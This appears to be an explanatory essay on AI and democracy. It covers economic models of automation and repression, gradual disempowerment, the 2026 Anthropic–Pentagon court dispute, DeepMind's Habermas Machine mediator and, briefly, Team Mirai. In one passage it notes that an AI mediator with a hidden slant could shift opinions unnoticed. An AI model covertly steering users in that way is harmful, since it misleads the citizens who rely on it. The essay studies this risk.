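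These figures don't measure political influence. In the same year that American workers received a record low share of income, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. The share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages would test the argument more directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from that of labour or ordinary capital.

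Rising wages wouldn't guarantee that workers keep their leverage either. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who find that wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and AI reaches it. If there is no limit, wages can keep rising as long as investment keeps pace with automation. Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified scenario inspired by this work, in which pay rises at first and then collapses before AI can do every task, so workers would feel most secure shortly before losing their leverage.

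### Would owners share the gains or repress workers?

The argument so far is verbal, but economists have begun to model parts of it. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, imagine a society divided into workers and owners of capital. Firms choose which tasks to automate. Workers decide whether to revolt without knowing how strong the regime is, and if enough of them join, they take over the capital. In the simplest version, the probability that the regime survives equals a worker's wage divided by the reward for joining a successful revolt. Since the reward grows with profits, this becomes:

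Probability of survival = (labour's share ÷ capital's share) ÷ β

β is the strength of the threat of revolt. If β is 3, the regime has a 50 percent chance of surviving when labour gets 60 percent of income, and a 33 percent chance when labour gets 50 percent. Each firm gains by automating, but its automation makes a revolt against all the owners more likely.

In the model, a government that acts for the owners can prevent a revolt by slowing automation, paying for public services that workers would lose if they revolted, or using repression. Doing so without repression gets more expensive as automation spreads, while repression costs a fixed share of output. Owners therefore come to prefer repression as capital accumulates, unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very costly. This result holds even if firms can invent new jobs for people.

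The long-run tipping point is β = α ÷ [4(1 − χ)(1 − R)], where α is the value workers get from public services, R is the cost of repression as a share of output, and χ is the risk that repression fails. In one illustration, Acemoglu and colleagues set α at 4, R at 0.65 and χ at 0.05, which puts the tipping point at about 3.0. If AI surveillance cut R to 0.3, the tipping point would fall to about 1.5, and much weaker threats would lead to repression.

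In another version of the model, society starts as a democracy, and the majority taxes owners as heavily as it can. Once capital is plentiful enough, owners prefer to overthrow the democracy if the tax rate is above 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R). This threshold is about 67 percent with the original numbers, and cheaper repression lowers it to about a third. These values are illustrations, not estimates.

Unlike in gradual disempowerment, the owners in the model know what they are doing and act together. The model also has no workers who own shares and no soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Real governments have both repressed and compensated angry workers. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while the American authorities answered the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new ways of compensating workers.

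Voters matter more in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025). Its model suggests that a system of one dollar, one vote may automate too much and a democracy too little. With American data, labour's share of income differs greatly between the two systems. This supports the economist Daniel Susskind's suggestion in Transformer's article that societies might choose to limit the jobs they hand over to AI. It also means that a falling labour share could be a result of weakening democracy as well as a cause.

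### Voters, pensioners and owners

Citizens would still have the vote, and a majority without jobs could elect a government that taxed AI and shared out the money. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered this kind of objection in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and that kings who once had absolute power ended up as figureheads. Legal rank can outlast real power, but the kings lost their power to people with money and armies of their own, and the process took centuries. Voters who saw something similar happening would have many elections to react.

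Citizens may also have leverage that doesn't come from work. The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) points out that data centres need land, water, electricity and local permits, and 71 percent of Americans in a Gallup survey in March opposed building one in their area. This gives towns some bargaining power over new construction, but they would have less over a data centre that is already running, and companies can look for a friendlier town or country.

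Democracies already support many people who don't work. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30 percent in 1967 to 13 percent in 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes all of the decline to higher Social Security benefits. He also considers abolishing the programme politically unthinkable. This is good evidence that voters can protect people whom employers no longer need.

However, pensioners paid into the system while they worked, and today's workers fund it partly because they expect to retire. A universal income for people who may never work would lack that support. Carvalho argues that elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to provide one, but he assumes that elites, not voters, would decide.

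*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes a more basic criticism about who loses power. It argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the AI systems and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it. The leading countries and companies are few enough to coordinate, and their leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The notes put the chance that all of humanity loses power, if developers have solved the alignment problem, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

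This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it is much less reassuring about democracy. Even on the notes' account, most people could lose their influence while a small number of owners and officials kept theirs, and such a state would not be a democracy. Democracy therefore depends on whether ordinary citizens keep some ownership of AI, or enough political power to tax those who own it.

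Competition may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. Twenty companies would struggle to agree to keep people in charge, but three might manage it, and a government can impose the same rules on all of them. Agreement is harder among countries because no government sits above them. Von Knebel argues that automation could also erode the advantages that once helped democracies outperform dictatorships. In a model by the economist Orlando Gomes (2026), output falls and AI declines under a harsh autocracy if its surveillance works poorly, but rapid AI progress can continue if it works well, so democracies can't count on autocracies to fall behind.

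Gradual change would also leave time to respond, and better AI might help to find solutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could easily cause unrest or a collapse in spending that would slow AI progress. The reply is that citizens would be losing the leverage they need to make a government respond. Both points can be true at different times, because voters are in a much better position to demand a tax on AI, or a share in its ownership, while most of them still have jobs.

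### Cheap expertise for citizens

AI could also strengthen citizens. Page argued in October 2026 that AI shifts power towards people who used to lack expertise. Patients can question doctors, customers can question companies, and voters can check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements. Politicians who expect this may make fewer dubious claims.

Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true information from false, about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search. The study supports the idea that AI informs voters, but not that it informs them better than older tools. AI may have a clearer advantage in work that nobody has time for. In 2016, Brazilian activists started a project whose software, Rosie, checked politicians' expense claims and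 published the suspicious ones.

So far, people use AI more to deal with the state than to speak up in politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of conversations with chatbots, found that looking up information, writing and working through documents made up 89.5 percent of users' messages on political subjects. Much of this was paperwork required by public programmes. Help with a benefits form or a tax dispute puts people in a stronger position with officials who know the rules better than they do. Brazilian lawyers also use AI, and Schneier on Security's *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (2025) treats lawsuits against the government as a form of civic participation.

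Governments can use cheap expertise too, as Page recognises. Near the end of the regime, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. An AI system could watch each citizen for a small fraction of what the Stasi's surveillance cost. Page points to evidence from China that local unrest has already led governments to buy more facial recognition technology, and Carvalho cites findings that these purchases quell unrest.

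Page's hopeful scenario depends on AI agents that serve the people who use them, and on enough competition and transparency to stop a few companies from slanting the answers. Even then, knowing more would not by itself give citizens leverage. A voter with a good AI assistant could show that a minister had lied, but would still need a court, a newspaper or an election to do something about it. Better-informed citizens could, however, notice earlier that those institutions were weakening, while strikes, taxes and votes still gave them a way to respond.

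## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over surveillance and weapons in 2026

A government that wants to use AI to watch its citizens or replace soldiers usually has to get it from a company. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and two courts have since reached opposite results on whether it had the power to do so.

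### The negotiations

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in place.

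In the autumn of 2025, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

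Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Improvements in the models could remove the first objection but would strengthen the second.

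### What AI adds to surveillance

American law puts most of its limits on how the government collects information. Police generally need a warrant to tap a phone or to get a long record of its movements from the phone company. But agencies can buy location records from commercial data brokers, and anyone can collect public posts. Until recently, nobody could read more than a small part of this material, because paying analysts to read it all would have cost too much.

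Suppose an agency lawfully holds a file on each of 260 million American adults, and an analyst needs an hour to read one. Reading them all would take about 130,000 people a year and, at $50 an hour, cost $13 billion. If an AI system could read a file for ten cents, the total would be $26 million. The prices are invented, but they illustrate how a practice that no legislature had banned could go from impractical to cheap without any change in the law or the data.

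Surveillance used to be expensive, so officials had to choose whom to watch and have some reason for the choice. If they can watch everyone, they can pick a critic first and search for an offence afterwards. People who expect this may stay away from a protest or avoid calling a journalist. Watching everyone also produces more mistakes. A system that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would put 260,000 innocent Americans under suspicion.

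Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's limits could still have restricted the Pentagon, because officials and companies can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. Analysing millions of purchased records may be lawful, for example, but Anthropic could object to it.

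### From a deadline to a blacklist

A military operation made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and the court record does not show what the executive's concern was.

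Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

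Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that in a narrow set of cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out, and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made his formal determinations, under two different laws, on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

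In a memo dated 2 March, Michael had given the official reasons. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that its terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

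Press accounts disagree about who wrote the decision. PJ Media quotes a Bloomberg Law report that credits the majority opinion to Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote it and Henderson dissented. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
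|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law that Congress passed after 2010 hearings on attacks on military networks | Section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | The Pentagon had to hear the company before acting | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough |
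| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read that language as aimed at covert attacks and found no sign that Anthropic planned one. By then, the government had stopped claiming that the company could tamper with Claude during an operation. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

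The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions". Claude had already refused some requests from government users. In one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

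The difference in wording explains how both rulings can stand. But the appeals court's reading is very broad, since most software has limits built in by its maker. Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggest subversion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

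The 2018 law requires the secretary to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This is a weak check if judges defer heavily to him. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether his determination was reasonable, and would resolve ambiguity in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

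### Did the government punish a critic?

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the wording of the laws does not explain this. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his timeline. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and acted only when he finally refused the contract term.

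Lin used the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody in the government had called the company a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The two explanations are hard to separate because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement.

Hegseth's deadline supports Katsas's view, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before that statement and made it depend on the contract. The scale of the punishment supports Lin's. A disagreement over military terms doesn't explain why the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude, or why a company that supplied the Pentagon could not buy Anthropic's products for unrelated work. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on suppliers. Lin was judging these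 wider measures as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

Retaliation for criticism is the part of the case that most directly concerns a democratic state. A government may choose its suppliers, but if it can ruin a company for criticising it, others will keep quiet. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

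### The case at the end of 2026

Lin's order still blocks the wider measures, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon order its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nothing suggests bad intent (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

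The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained that Anthropic's terms barred Claude from battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the earlier negotiations, in which Anthropic refused only two uses. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reports that the company had allowed weapons development.

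### Who should set the limits?

The democratic case for Anthropic's refusal is that a company's veto can check a government that abuses its power. When AI replaces analysts and soldiers who could have refused to take part, its supplier can refuse instead. Courts may never hear of a secret surveillance programme, and the officials who run it are the first to judge whether it is lawful. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so he was not trying to stop the government from buying such tools elsewhere.

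The case against Anthropic's position starts from the fact that nobody elected Amodei. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but citizens have no comparable control over a company's terms of use. Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming essential to military operations while keeping control over lawful uses. Another company could use the same power for worse ends, such as refusing to let tax inspectors use its model to audit its friends, or withdrawing the model from a government whose policies its owner disliked.

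Both arguments are sound, and much depends on what "lawful" covers. If the law already protected citizens against AI surveillance, a company would have little reason to add its own rules, and the Pentagon's demand would be reasonable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that legislators should set the limits. A statute would bind every agency and supplier, whoever ran them, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it. For example, it could require a warrant before an agency analyses purchased data about Americans in bulk, which would restore some of the protection people had when such analysis was expensive.

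Congress would still have to pass such a law and make the executive obey it, but its power over the executive has fallen sharply. Until it does, a company's refusal may be the only limit on some uses. That is a reason to tolerate the refusal, but not to treat it as a good permanent arrangement.

### How much protection a contract gives

The case is a rare real-world test of contract terms as a safeguard. Anthropic kept its two limits, but they didn't bind the government for long, because the Pentagon could turn to suppliers that accepted its terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract or seeing how the military used Claude. Even after talks collapsed, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker. The record contains no sign that this broke the terms, but Anthropic would have had trouble finding out if it had.

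Because Anthropic refused the standard term, the public did learn what the Pentagon wanted, and the resulting lawsuit made the government defend its reasons on the public record.

Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which told Lin that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The company could survive that loss, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, but a smaller company might not have risked refusing. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

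Training a model to refuse certain tasks gives stronger protection because it works even where the company can't monitor how the model is used. But Katsas treated such training as manipulation. If his reading stands, a secretary who wanted fully obedient AI could cite a model's trained refusals as grounds for excluding its maker. These could include refusals to help with a coup, which Forethought recommends training models to make. A government that wanted those refusals could avoid the problem by requiring them in its contracts.

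The dispute is much weaker evidence about a coup. Nobody in it tried to seize power, and the record doesn't show that the Pentagon planned either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. The government argued its case in court, and Lin's order still restrains it. A plotter willing to defy the courts could also ignore a supplier's terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, so no court has decided whether a government could take a model its maker refused to provide.

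## The Habermas Machine: an AI that helps groups find common ground

Language models can also help citizens work out what they want from their government. In October 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* that an AI mediator had helped small groups in Britain agree on divisive questions. In their paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, they named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can lead people to agreement. Summerfield and Botvinick, whose review of AI and democracy appeared the same year, helped build it.

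The machine addresses what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that democracies want equal votes, wide participation and careful discussion, but usually get only two of the three. Elections involve millions of people on equal terms but with little discussion. Online forums let many people discuss, but organised groups can dominate them. A citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group meets to discuss a policy, is equal and thoughtful but small and expensive. An AI that could mediate among thousands of people might ease this trade-off.

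### How the machine writes a statement

Each person in a group of about five has five minutes to write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts 16 "group statements", each meant to express what the group has in common.

A second, smaller model then predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, based on the paragraph that person wrote. This gives a predicted ranking of the drafts for each participant. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines these predicted rankings to pick a winner before anybody sees a statement.

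A small invented example shows how the vote works. Suppose five people discuss the voting age and the model has drafted three statements. Statement A would lower the age to 16 for all elections, B would keep it at 18, and C would try 16 in local elections first. The model predicts these rankings:

| Participant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | C | B |
| Ben | A | C | B |
| Cara | B | C | A |
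| Dev | B | C | A |
| Eve | C | A | B |

If each person voted only for a favourite, A and B would tie with two votes each, and C would come last. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. Cara, Dev and Eve prefer C to A, while Ann, Ben and Eve prefer C to B. C therefore wins both comparisons three to two and becomes the group statement, although only Eve ranked it first.

Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When this happens with three statements, the method picks the one that lost most narrowly. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when a model writes 16 at a time.

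The result depends on the model's predictions of how people would rank the statements. If the model wrongly predicted from Eve's paragraph that she would rank A first and C second, A would beat both B and C by three to two, and the machine would offer one side's position as common ground. People could also distort the predictions deliberately. If Ann and Ben wrote paragraphs so extreme that the model predicted they would rank C, the compromise, last, C would lose to B by four to one, and A and B would tie for first.

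The machine runs the simulated election several times and shows participants several winning statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) puts the number at four in one of the experiments. Participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one. Each person then privately writes a criticism of it, and the machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the group ranks again. A round takes about 15 minutes. Participants can therefore reject a bad draft, but they can't choose a good one that the machine hasn't shown them.

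Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to test which ones mattered, and report that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The small prediction model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, also did better than a much larger general-purpose model that had only received instructions.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training, and they earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants ranked a statement from their mediator against one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine also wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

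The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators', at about 126 words against 105, and people tended to prefer longer statements. They still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

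Participants' criticisms improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might favour a text only because they had worked on it, so the researchers also tested some revisions that ignored the criticisms. Participants preferred the revisions that used the criticisms.

### How much opinions moved

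The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. If four out of five people agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the gap is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. The average gap grew by about eight points after groups used the machine. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the gap by 40 points, so the increase is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

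Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups moved no closer together. But they didn't talk to each other either, so the experiment doesn't compare the machine with live discussion. Live discussion did bring views closer together in the American experiment with 500 voters.

Opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from the method of consulting each person privately and then proposing a text, whether the mediator is a human or an AI. In that case, AI's main contribution is to make the method fast and cheap.

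### What happened to minority views

A mediator can produce agreement by ignoring whoever disagrees. To check for this, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line between full agreement and full disagreement with the proposal. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent after the criticisms.

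Participants' own opinions, however, moved towards the majority more often, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that statements slanted towards the majority caused this. Their measure captures which side a text leans towards but not whether it includes the minority's reasons, so a statement could score as balanced and still leave out the best argument against it.

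### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose by a similar amount, and on five questions opinion moved in the same direction across groups.

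| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker. Opinions on Brexit didn't change, which suggests the method has little effect on issues where people took sides long ago.

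Four of the five shifts were towards positions more common on the left, which could reflect political bias in the model. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction in which its views moved, but a test with 200 people could miss a small effect. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine, and unlike in a real assembly, no experts gave evidence.

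### Is this deliberation?

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's process isn't deliberation, because participants never have to defend their views to one another. They write twice and judge the machine's writing twice. In a real discussion, somebody can ask for a reason, find it weak and say so, and people may work out what they think in the process. The machine instead takes opinions as given and searches for a text that suits them.

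Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind agree that private mediation may fail to build trust and empathy, but note that people may also be more candid when nobody can judge them. In surveys, participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never reported unwanted pressure. The researchers also stress that small meetings leave out people who have to live with the decisions, and that a digital process could include some of them.

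Palomo Hernández also objects to treating agreement as the goal. On his reading of Habermas, a discussion works only if people are open to agreement, but it can properly end without agreement. The voting rule does always produce a winner, even if everyone dislikes every draft. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. A public version could also report how strongly people endorsed the winner, and declare failure when few people endorsed it.

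Habermas, who died in March 2026, rejected the association. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports that he told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. DeepMind said it would not use the name for future projects. His objection affects how to interpret the experiment but not the measurements.

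### Who controls the mediator

To choose the questions for debate, DeepMind's researchers wrote 175 examples, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and kept about 5,500 after removing those that were unclear or likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets designers decide what people may debate, though he concedes that citizens could choose the questions in future. The final list did include immigration and Brexit, so the researchers didn't avoid every hard subject.

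Control of the model is harder to share. Chatbots that argue for one side can change people's opinions, and an AI mediator with a hidden slant might do so less noticeably, because participants can't read the paragraphs it is supposed to summarise. Palomo Hernández adds that Google benefits from appearing to support democracy while governments consider regulating it.

Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the predicted rankings and letting them make corrections. This would help with unintentional errors, which may be more common for people who write in non-standard English. It would not stop an operator from slanting the drafts. The researchers leave open who should train and run such a system. An election commission or a parliament would be a more natural choice than a company, particularly if outsiders could inspect the model.

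### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of up to five people, small enough for a human mediator. The case for using AI rests largely on much bigger groups, which the researchers haven't tested. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, combining those statements in clusters of ten tables, and then combining the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the text at every stage.

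Minority views could be lost along the way. If one resident in ten holds a view, each table has about one such person, and if the tables' statements leave the view out, it won't reach any later stage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries represented minority views less well. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours using AI this way, also warns that the order of the contributions can affect a summary.

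However large the group, each person still has to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Simulated citizens have so far been poor substitutes for real ones. In 2017, the organisers of a South Korean deliberation about two nuclear reactors drew their panel from people who had answered an initial survey. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents from those survey answers. The agents failed to reproduce even the opinions in that survey, and they gave too little weight to their peers' arguments.

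### Trials since 2025

Later studies have mostly tested other tools rather than repeating DeepMind's experiment, with less striking results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed in a live chat how to divide money among charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and people felt about equally well heard. This suggests that adding AI to a discussion isn't enough to improve it. It doesn't contradict the *Science* result, because joining a conversation is a different task from drafting a joint text.

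Trials with local governments are starting to test AI on real decisions. In Camden, London, more than 1,200 residents told the council what would matter most to them if they needed social care, and 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough, then discussed the subject online. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that runs the trial, reports that participants bonded and that seeing each other on video at the start was crucial. Several disliked the audio-only parts, and the Habermas Machine uses neither video nor audio.

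In April 2026, researchers in Kirklees, in northern England, held two small citizens' meetings on local climate action, one with an AI assistant and one without. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes the design. With only one meeting of each kind, any difference in results could be due to who happened to attend.

Governments mostly use AI for simpler tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers 22 countries and finds that the most common uses are sorting comments, answering questions and translating. In Cambridge, an AI tool halved the time needed to analyse consultation responses. DemNext, which works on citizens' assemblies, welcomes live translation and captions but warns against AI that weighs competing views on citizens' behalf. The Habermas Machine comes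 close to doing that, although participants vote on the result.

### What the experiment supports

The *Science* study is good evidence that an AI mediator can quickly write a statement that most of a small group will endorse, and that the process can bring their opinions somewhat closer. It involved thousands of people, and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance. But the participants were paid volunteers, and their answers didn't change any law. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. Ann and Ben have little reason to exaggerate their views in an experiment, but they might if the statement decided the voting age.

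A better statement also improves democracy only if somebody with power acts on it. The researchers give the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys, where a new formula replaced one that people had criticised as unfair, but only after 20 years and many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and the public. AI could shorten the work of collecting and reconciling opinions, but it could not make the authorities adopt the result. A government that wanted only the appearance of consultation could ignore a machine-written consensus as easily as any other.

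## Team Mirai: a Japanese party that consults voters with AI

Team Mirai ("mirai" means "future"), a Japanese party, uses AI to ask voters what they think and changes its platform in response to some of the answers. The people who used the Habermas Machine, by contrast, had no way to turn their statements into policy. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, founded the party in May 2025, and nine months later it won 11 seats in the lower house.

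### From outsider to party leader

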